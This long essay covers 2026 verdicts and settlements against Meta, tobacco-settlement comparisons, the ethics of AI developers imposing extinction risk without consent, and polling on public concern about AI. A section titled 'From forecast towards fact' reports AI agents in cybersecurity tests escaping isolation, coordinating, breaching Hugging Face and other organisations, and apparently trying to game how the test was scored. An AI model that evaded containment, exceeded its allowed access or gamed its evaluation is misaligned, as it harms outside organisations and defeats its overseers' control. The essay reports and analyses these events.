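Plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over the design of the apps rather than the posts on them. Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as KGM, said she had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively since childhood and that they had contributed to her depression. TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled before the trial. Lawyers for Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, disputed whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and blamed alleged abuse by her parents, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026).

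On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, after deciding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Meta has to pay 70 percent. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and were not unanimous. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that this was the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products. One juror said, "We wanted them to feel it." MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies had said they would appeal.

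The jury had to decide only whether the apps had harmed one young woman, so its verdict did not settle the scientific dispute. The apps could have harmed her even if they made no measurable difference to the average teenager.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, instead accused Meta of misleading the public about risks to children, including sexual exploitation. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury agreed and ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That was the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*.

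In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers public health or safety, such as polluting a river. He ordered it to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating the harm to young people. He compared Meta to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls, because the harm to children does not "stay contained by its platforms" (Los Angeles Times, *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, 2026). This is the closest anyone has come to identifying a social media equivalent of second-hand smoke because, if he is right, even a child who has never opened Instagram can be harmed by it.

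His order was narrower than his reasoning. For five years, it limits teenagers' monthly use and restricts notifications, among other things. But Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplaying videos, the features at the centre of the addiction charge. Meta said it would appeal.

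New Mexico also won a far larger penalty in October, when another judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. That case arose from an earlier privacy scandal, in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The judge calculated that state law would justify more than $219 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. Meta is appealing that ruling too.

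### The $17 billion settlement

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in 2023, and four of them went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg had testified, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general while denying wrongdoing. Only New Mexico, Texas and Florida did not join the settlement.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must stop showing them how many likes a post has, remove cosmetic surgery filters and offer them a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. It agreed to offer this feed three weeks after a judge decided he could not order it to change its algorithm. An independent auditor will check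 compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) that some of the changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation.

She was less impressed by the money, which she called "hardly a body blow". Meta had made a profit of about $16 billion in the previous quarter. Spread over ten years, the $17 billion comes to less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue a year. The tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to pay almost five times as much a year, before adjusting for inflation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" and promised to see Meta at trial, according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*.

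How the money is raised and spent matters more than the amount. Cigarette makers paid for their settlement by raising prices, which led people to smoke less. Meta's users pay nothing, so the payments won't discourage anyone from opening Instagram. Some of the tobacco money went to the "truth" campaign, which attacked the industry, whereas the attorneys general have mostly talked of spending Meta's on mental health services and after-school programmes. Any drop in teenagers' use of the apps will come from the time limits, which depend on Meta detecting their age and parents leaving the limits on.

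The deal also let Meta present itself as the responsible company, three weeks after it had been a public nuisance. Philip Morris never managed this with its "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign. Meta now describes the restrictions as an industry standard and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, reports that Meta will hold back $5.3 billion unless those two companies reach similar agreements with the states. If they do, the daily limit for teenagers drops to one hour.

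### Failure, or tobacco's slow success?

Up to the end of 2025, there is a strong case that the moment failed. After more than four years of hearings, apologies and leaked documents, Congress had not passed the main bill, judges had blocked several state laws and Meta was richer than ever. The outrage was real and widespread in both parties, but it produced few laws that bound the companies.

The case for slow success depends on the lawsuits, which are linked fairly directly to Haugen. According to the Los Angeles Times, the states' suit came out of an investigation that followed the *Wall Street Journal* stories. The usual comparison also makes tobacco look slower than it was. The 1998 tobacco settlement came nearly five decades after the first strong evidence on lung cancer, in 1950, but only about four and a half years after the main internal papers were published in 1994. Meta settled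 with the states not quite five years after the first stories from Haugen's documents, so the time from documents to settlement was similar, even though the science on social media was much weaker.

The Los Angeles cases suggest that the companies now fear juries. A second trial there, with two teenage plaintiffs, was due to open in early November 2026. Meta settled with the second plaintiff after jury selection had started, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), and Snap settled the following Monday, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports. Morris, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, puts Meta's payments to the two at $7 million in total. At that average of $3.5 million, settling the roughly 9,800 such cases pending against the four big companies would cost about $34 billion, twice the states'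 settlement. That is far too high as a forecast, because lawyers try strong cases first and many of the others will fail, but it shows why one $6 million verdict worried companies worth trillions.

On balance, slow success better describes what happened to the companies' legal position. It is unknown whether children are better off, since Meta has up to a year to make the changes and its appeals in New Mexico could take years. The settlements also keep evidence and executives out of court, which reduces the kind of exposure that badly damaged tobacco's reputation.

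The disclosures may also have made companies less willing to study harm. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on child safety in its virtual reality products, and whistleblowers said the interference had grown after Haugen's leak. Meta denied the accusations. Whether or not they are true, companies have an incentive to avoid such research, because lawyers can show a jury internal findings about, for example, how an app makes teenage girls feel.

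### The delay and AI

Several people who lived through this have drawn a lesson for AI, mostly about timing. When Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023, he said that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and had to act on AI before the risks became real. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin (2023) argued similarly in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill, and We're Out of Blue Pills* that social media was humanity's first contact with AI and that humanity lost, because by the time people saw the damage, too much of their social and political life depended on the platforms. They wanted governments to deal with AI before people came to depend on it.

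In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (2024), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier blamed the delay on governments that had left the platforms largely unregulated. They expected AI companies also to rely on advertising, surveil users and make it hard for customers to leave.

Meta's record supports them on the danger of waiting. Its revenue grew by 70 percent between Haugen's testimony and the year before the trials, so it could easily pay when the bill came. But all three pieces of advice predate the verdicts of 2026, and lawyers for AI's alleged victims have something to build on, which Kaley's did not. Biedscheid's order already covers Meta's chatbots, and UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health* reports that state attorneys general are bringing similar claims about product design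 against OpenAI. That could shorten the wait for people a chatbot has already hurt, but it does much less for Blumenthal's aim of acting before anyone was hurt.

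## What does it mean to say that AI developers impose risk without consent?

Campaigners against frontier AI developers complain that the companies are exposing everyone on Earth to a chance of catastrophe that hardly anyone agreed to take. This is an imposed risk, meaning one that people have not agreed to and cannot easily escape. Second-hand smoke was an imposed risk too, but a waitress in a smoky bar could at least look for another job. Most of these campaigners have no plaintiff like Kaley, who could tell a Los Angeles jury when she started using Instagram and what she believed it had done to her, because the harm they fear most has not happened.

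### The charge in its makers' words

The best-known version of this charge comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In February 2026 he accused governments of a dereliction of duty for letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He also believes that the head of every main AI company wants to stop but can't, because rivals would overtake the company and investors would sack him, an excuse that tobacco campaigners never offered the seven chief executives.

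Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that nobody could control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He therefore compares its developers to scientists who experiment on human subjects. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025, he argued that people cannot give informed consent to a system whose behaviour nobody can explain or predict. If he is right, asking people for their consent would not solve the problem. On another podcast, *The Great Simplification*, in 2026, he compared the developers' work to experiments that make viruses more dangerous and gave his general rule as "don't create something you don't control". He rejected a pause as inadequate and called for a permanent ban.

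Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* treats products already in use as a form of experimentation. Medical researchers have codes such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979, but technology companies constantly test social media and AI on the public without comparable checks.

Campaign groups mostly talk about the danger and say little about consent. ControlAI, a non-profit organisation working in Britain and the United States, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence because it could wipe out humanity. ControlAI touches on consent mainly when it complains, in *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, that there has been "little broad public discussion" of the threat. PauseAI, a protest group, would halt only the largest general-purpose models. The group describes ignoring the experts' warning as "stunningly reckless" in one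 of its flyers.

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes consent an explicit condition. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. Developers would therefore need public support even if scientists considered superintelligence safe. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement doesn't specify how much support would be enough or who would measure it. Russell, who signed it, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety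 measures, which leaves out the public.

### The argument, step by step

Put together, these complaints make an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Leading developers themselves say that there is a real chance the technology they are building will cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.
2. The people who would suffer cannot opt out.
3. Neither those people nor anyone entitled to speak for them has authorised the risk.
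4. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death that they cannot escape and that nobody entitled to do so has authorised.
5. The developers are therefore doing wrong.

The first premise is easy to document. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the risk at between 10 and 25 percent that same year. The second premise is hardly in dispute, since extinction would also kill people who had never used a chatbot.

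The fourth premise looks obvious, and an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström shows why. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström argues that the AI companies are gambling with far more lives, at odds nobody knows. Unlike the driver, they have not asked the people they put at risk.

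### Roulette and the gas stove

Philosophers have been trying for half a century to work out when it is wrong to impose a risk. Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believed that people have rights that nobody may violate, even for the general good. Killing someone violates those rights, but if imposing a one-in-a-billion chance of death does too, nobody may drive a car. If it doesn't, there must be a threshold, and we can't work out where it lies from the idea of a right alone. Nozick considered allowing some risky acts as long as those responsible compensate anyone they hurt, but compensation is impossible if everyone is killed.

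Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed Russian roulette about 40 years before Russell's warning. In her essay *Imposing Risks* (1986), she compared it with using a gas stove, which slightly raises the chance that the neighbours will die in an explosion. Hardly anyone would object to the stove, although the neighbours haven't consented to the risk any more than the roulette player's victim has. Lack of consent therefore can't fully explain why the roulette is wrong. The size and purpose of the risk also matter.

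Russell's comparison to Russian roulette assumes answers that favour his argument on both of these points. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17 percent chance of death, which is within Amodei's range but far above many other researchers' estimates. Russian roulette also has no worthwhile purpose, whereas the companies say they are trying to cure diseases.

Medicine's rule of informed consent doesn't transfer well to large projects. As Häggström explains, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that if everyone affected by a project could veto it, one objector could stop a railway. Without a veto, some people bear risks they haven't agreed to. Hansson's solution, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from the presumption that nobody may expose you to danger, and allows exceptions only within a fair system of risk-taking that also works to your advantage.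 For example, drivers endanger one another, but most of them gain from having roads.

AI development does badly by this standard. A farmer in Niger might benefit from a medicine that an AI helped to discover, but she imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI's shareholders and has no say in how much risk they impose on her.

In *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff review this debate and describe why two simple answers fail. A ban on all imposed risk would bring ordinary life to a halt, while a rule that allows any risk with large enough total benefits could let the majority put the dangers on a few people. The fourth premise needs to avoid both extremes. A more defensible version is that it is wrong to impose a large risk of death on people who get neither a fair share of the benefits nor a fair say in the decision. The charge against AI developers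 then depends on the size of the risk and how the decision is made, as well as on the absence of consent.

### One percent of eight billion people

A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, an average over 99 cases in which everyone lives and one in which everyone dies.

Safety regulators have long had to decide how much risk a factory may impose on its neighbours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year as the most that nearly any worker should face. For members of the public on whom a risk is imposed in the wider interest of society, it set the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year. Because these limits are annual, the table compares them with an estimate for AI by assuming that the AI risk is spread over ten years.

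| Total chance of extinction over ten years | Expected deaths | Each person's yearly risk | Compared with the British limit for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 8 million | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |
| 1 percent | 80 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher |
| 10 percent | 800 million | About 1 in 100 | About 100 times higher |

At 1 percent, everyone on Earth would face the yearly risk that Britain allows for workers in its most dangerous jobs. If the 1 percent were spread over a century, the yearly risk would be right at Britain's limit for the public.

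Regulators also set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The British body considered an accident with 50 or more deaths intolerable if its yearly chance was above 1 in 5,000. Dutch guidelines for industrial sites allowed an accident that killed ten people to happen at most once in 100,000 years, and required accidents to be 100 times rarer for every tenfold increase in deaths. For an accident that killed 8 billion people, the Dutch formula gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 60 billion trillion. The formula is no use at this scale because nobody could show that a technology met that limit.

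Häggström is also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction gives 8,000 expected deaths, but he would not forbid a technology on that calculation alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction, since AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that such a limit can't apply to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

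### Do people mind risks more when they haven't chosen them?

Campaigners often assume that people will accept far more danger if they have chosen it, an idea that goes back to the engineer Chauncey Starr. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on or earned from various activities. He found that, for a similar benefit, people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power.

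Starr assumed that the risks society tolerates are the ones people find acceptable. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly instead. Their 76 respondents, members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses, rated 30 activities and technologies. The respondents tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar, controllable and well-understood ones. Involuntary risks also tend to be less familiar, controllable and well understood, so choice may explain less of Starr's ratio than he thought.

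The sample is small, old and unrepresentative, but the correction matters for AI. The danger of superintelligence is involuntary, but it is also unfamiliar, poorly understood and potentially total, so a person who dislikes it may care very little about not having been asked. Whether imposing the risk is wrong is a separate question from whether the consent charge persuades people, and neither study settles it.

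### Objections

The public never voted on whether to adopt electricity, cars or aeroplanes, and all three have killed people who never agreed to the danger. Häggström himself says that giving everyone a veto would have ended technological progress. But these technologies did their damage one accident at a time, and engineers and governments learned from each. A better comparison for AI is the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it almost certainly wouldn't, but their report, dated 1946, still recommended further work. Häggström sees similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and asked for more research. Unlike OpenAI, though, the physicists could calculate the reaction they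 were worried about.

A harder objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Amodei gave his range in an interview, without a calculation. Yampolskiy has put the chance of extinction above 99 percent, but he told The Great Simplification that he uses the number only to express his belief that control is impossible. Some prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think the danger is negligible. If they are right, the companies impose only a negligible risk, like the one in Thomson's stove example.

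Häggström replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their present tests can't show this. Testers cannot try every situation, and a capable model might hide its abilities from them. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes a more practical approach. Companies would decide how much risk is tolerable but rely mainly on limits to a model's capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk. Uncertainty about the risk doesn't clearly favor the companies, since no regulator would license a chemical plant whose owner put the chance of destroying the town at somewhere between zero and 25 percent.

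A ban would also impose a risk without consent. A cancer patient could die waiting for a drug that AI would have found. The economist Charles Jones analyzed this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In one of his examples, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but adds a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. If every doubling of income makes people better off by the same amount, society should run the risk for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction by the end. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich, society should stop after a few years. When Jones assumed that AI would also lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rose a good deal, because people would be accepting a higher risk of dying from AI in return for a lower risk of dying from other causes.

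Campaigners answer that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. Yampolskiy would allow systems that do one job, such as predicting how proteins fold, and PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI legal. Whether narrow tools would find the same drugs is an open question. Jones's calculation also assumes a single decision-maker who weighs everybody's interests, so it doesn't settle who should get to decide.

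The remaining objection is that people have already consented to the risk by electing governments that allow AI development, just as they consent to power stations. Häggström thinks real consent would require elections in which AI risk was a leading issue and voters understood it. This standard is too demanding, because hardly any policy has ever met it. A better answer is that most of the leading developers are based in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people, and citizens of other countries can't vote in its elections.

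It is also hard to tell whether the public approves of AI development. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI that she agreed with its campaigners but could not act without public support. Voters' silence may mean that they are content to leave AI to the companies, or that nobody has asked them. The consent charge is therefore stronger as a demand for a proper public decision than as a claim that each person must agree.

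### From forecast towards fact

Until 2026 the charge rested on what AI might do. Then, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were in contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

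Other cases soon followed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after revealing that its agents had probed US government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

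Yampolskiy treated the Hugging Face attack as vindication. He had published work in 2012 on how AI would escape confinement, and he told The Great Simplification that "our predictions were spot on". He described thousands of agents, more than METR counted. The attack shows that containment can fail, but it is weak evidence for his belief that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The victims could recover from these breaches, and the companies investigated and disclosed them.

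The incidents matter to the consent argument in a narrower way, because they show that developers expose outsiders to danger from their systems without asking, and can do so before they release anything. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no way to opt out. Lawrence's test of whether somebody knowingly created a danger is also easier to meet now, since after July no frontier developer could claim that it did not know its tests might hurt strangers.

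### Firebombs and the language of blame

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Security guards put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. Two days later someone in a car appeared to fire a shot at the same house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun. Thubron's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire* reports no motive.

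Prosecutors charged the 20-year-old with attempted murder and attempted arson. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and that officers found a document advocating the killing of AI executives and investors. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing in July and that details about his mental health emerged in court.

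The man suspected of firebombing Sam Altman's home made a version of the consent charge in his online essays. He complained that "a few insecure men at the top" had already made the choice for everyone else (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, 2026). That doesn't prove that campaigners' language led to the attack, and many people who use similar words have never hurt anyone. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic allegedly threatened its employees' children over a different grievance, which he called a theft.

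Sam Altman blamed the Molotov cocktail attack on his home at least partly on words. He wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", referring to a recent article about him (Business Today, *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*). He also called people's anxiety about AI "justified" and asked both sides to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*, 2026).

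The roulette image could encourage violence, because most people think that someone with a gun to his head may fight back. But hurting an executive would not remove the risk. By Russell's own account, investors would replace any chief executive who stopped, and rivals would carry on. A petrol bomb thrown at a house at night also endangers a family, guards and neighbours who had no say in the matter.

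Campaign groups quickly condemned the attack. Stop AI, which wants to end frontier development, said it did not condone "any violence whatsoever", according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*. PauseAI told The Decoder that the suspect had never been one of its activists. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, where he posted 34 messages and a moderator warned him about an ambiguous one. The group banned him after the attack. It also argued that people with legitimate fears need peaceful outlets, or more of them may act alone. That is plausible, but this suspect had already had such an outlet for about two years.

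## Does the charge of imposed risk move the public?

The charge against AI developers is that their work could end in catastrophe and that nobody gave them permission to risk it. Pollsters have mostly asked about the first claim. Many people say they believe it, but few act as if they do, and campaigners who share the fear now disagree about whether to mention extinction to the public.

### Belief without urgency

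The political magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

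So only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. That is roughly a third of the voters who ranked AI highly, little more than the 27 percent of all voters who expected extinction. Rounding makes the one-third share uncertain, but most people who ranked AI highly probably had some other reason, such as their jobs.

Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. He cites abortion, where polls gave little hint of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

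Some voters may instead say "likely" without much conviction because a pollster has just raised the subject. If they truly expected humanity to die out, they would presumably rank that above the price of petrol. Others may believe it but see nothing they could do, like the nuclear disarmament activists in Benford's study. The poll can't distinguish between these groups, and a campaign would have to treat them differently.

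In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works mostly for Democrats, surveyed 8,559 people. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more over the previous year than any other issue.

People agree more readily with the warning when a pollster presents it as a statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines responses to the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 31 percent in that sample who disagreed.

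The dissenters' most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. Another 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent said it was not a threat yet. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Another could not get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that the danger was a long way off. About 9 percent thought people would always control AI, often because people program it.

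The comments date from 2023. Since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, it has been harder to argue that a program does only what its makers tell it. But only a minority of commenters made that objection, and the incident is a much weaker reply to someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but worries more about the climate.

### What would make people act?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors who feared an AI catastrophe spent about a decade funding efforts to persuade elite institutions. Campaigners have only recently turned to the general public. Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, told the paper that there was a "massive awareness gap", which implies that more people need to hear the warning. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from its own research.

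*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes Seismic's MaxDiff test, which 1,063 Americans took online on 20 and 21 October 2025. The test was meant to find out what would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

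Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came second, and the three of them did almost equally well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Inequality and mental health did worse, partly because people disliked one mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of six.

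Consent was not one of the six themes. The researchers compared the messages by theme and by tactic, such as a direct statement of risk, an appeal to consensus or a short story. Even if one of the existential-risk messages had complained that nobody agreed to the danger, averaging the results for the theme would have hidden its effect. The test is therefore evidence against leading with extinction, but it doesn't show whether the charge of imposed risk moves the public.

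Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons for the poor result. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with AI.

The first two reasons fit the researchers' own data badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they beat three other themes. A reader also doesn't need to understand exponential growth to react to a single sentence. The third reason is more convincing, and the researchers defend it against an obvious counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected opinion although nobody had lived through a nuclear war of that kind. The researchers answer that everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima,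 and that millions of people could still remember the bombing of their own cities.

Another survey from October 2025 produced a similar order using a different method. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and jobs. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth. The top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12, but the margins of error below the top three overlap so much that superintelligence may not really rank behind plagiarism, which came ninth.

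Relationships with chatbots came fifteenth in Clearer Thinking's survey. But in Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60 percent) than on jobs (57 percent). The wording probably explains much of the difference between the surveys. Clearer Thinking described bonds that people form with AI companions, which many respondents may see as a problem for other people, whereas Seismic asked about relationships in general.

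Neither survey observed what people did. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to doing so in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to the field, reports the results. Each participant read about one kind of AI harm. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines every group, so it can't show which text moved people.

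Jobs came first in the American ranking but did only moderately well in Britain. Seismic's focus groups suggest why. People cared a great deal about losing their jobs, but rarely saw it as a political matter and often felt it was up to them to retrain. The most worrying message can therefore still produce few signatures.

In the trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The consent charge, that a few companies are gambling with everyone's lives without asking, ought to make people angrier than a warning that AI may kill everyone, because it blames someone. The warning is mainly frightening and doesn't have to blame anybody. That is only a guess, because the trial compared harms, not accusations. Anger also doesn't always predict action, since in Hammond's survey it did not predict which smokers would quit.

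The essay supports its case by comparing PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair, since marching takes far more effort than signing, but the small turnout still suggests that PauseAI's graver warning has not mobilized many people.

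### An hour with the argument

A full explanation may succeed where a slogan in a list fails. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after.

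About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The researchers asked how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The rise in the median overstates the change. People chose between seven bands, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, so a small shift in answers could move the median by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

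The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed before Soares spoke that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In comparison, 70 percent of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study had no comparison group, the second survey came minutes after the talk, and Soares helped write the paper. At most, the study can show that people who are already curious may find the case somewhat more convincing after hearing it for an hour.

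Shorter explanations have had mixed results. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent three minutes reading an article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent were more supportive of federal regulation. Clearer Thinking found almost no effect from adding a longer description with examples to a one-sentence definition of each of its 16 concerns. The 203 people who saw the longer version were more worried than the 200 who saw only the definition by 0.14 points on the five-step scale, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

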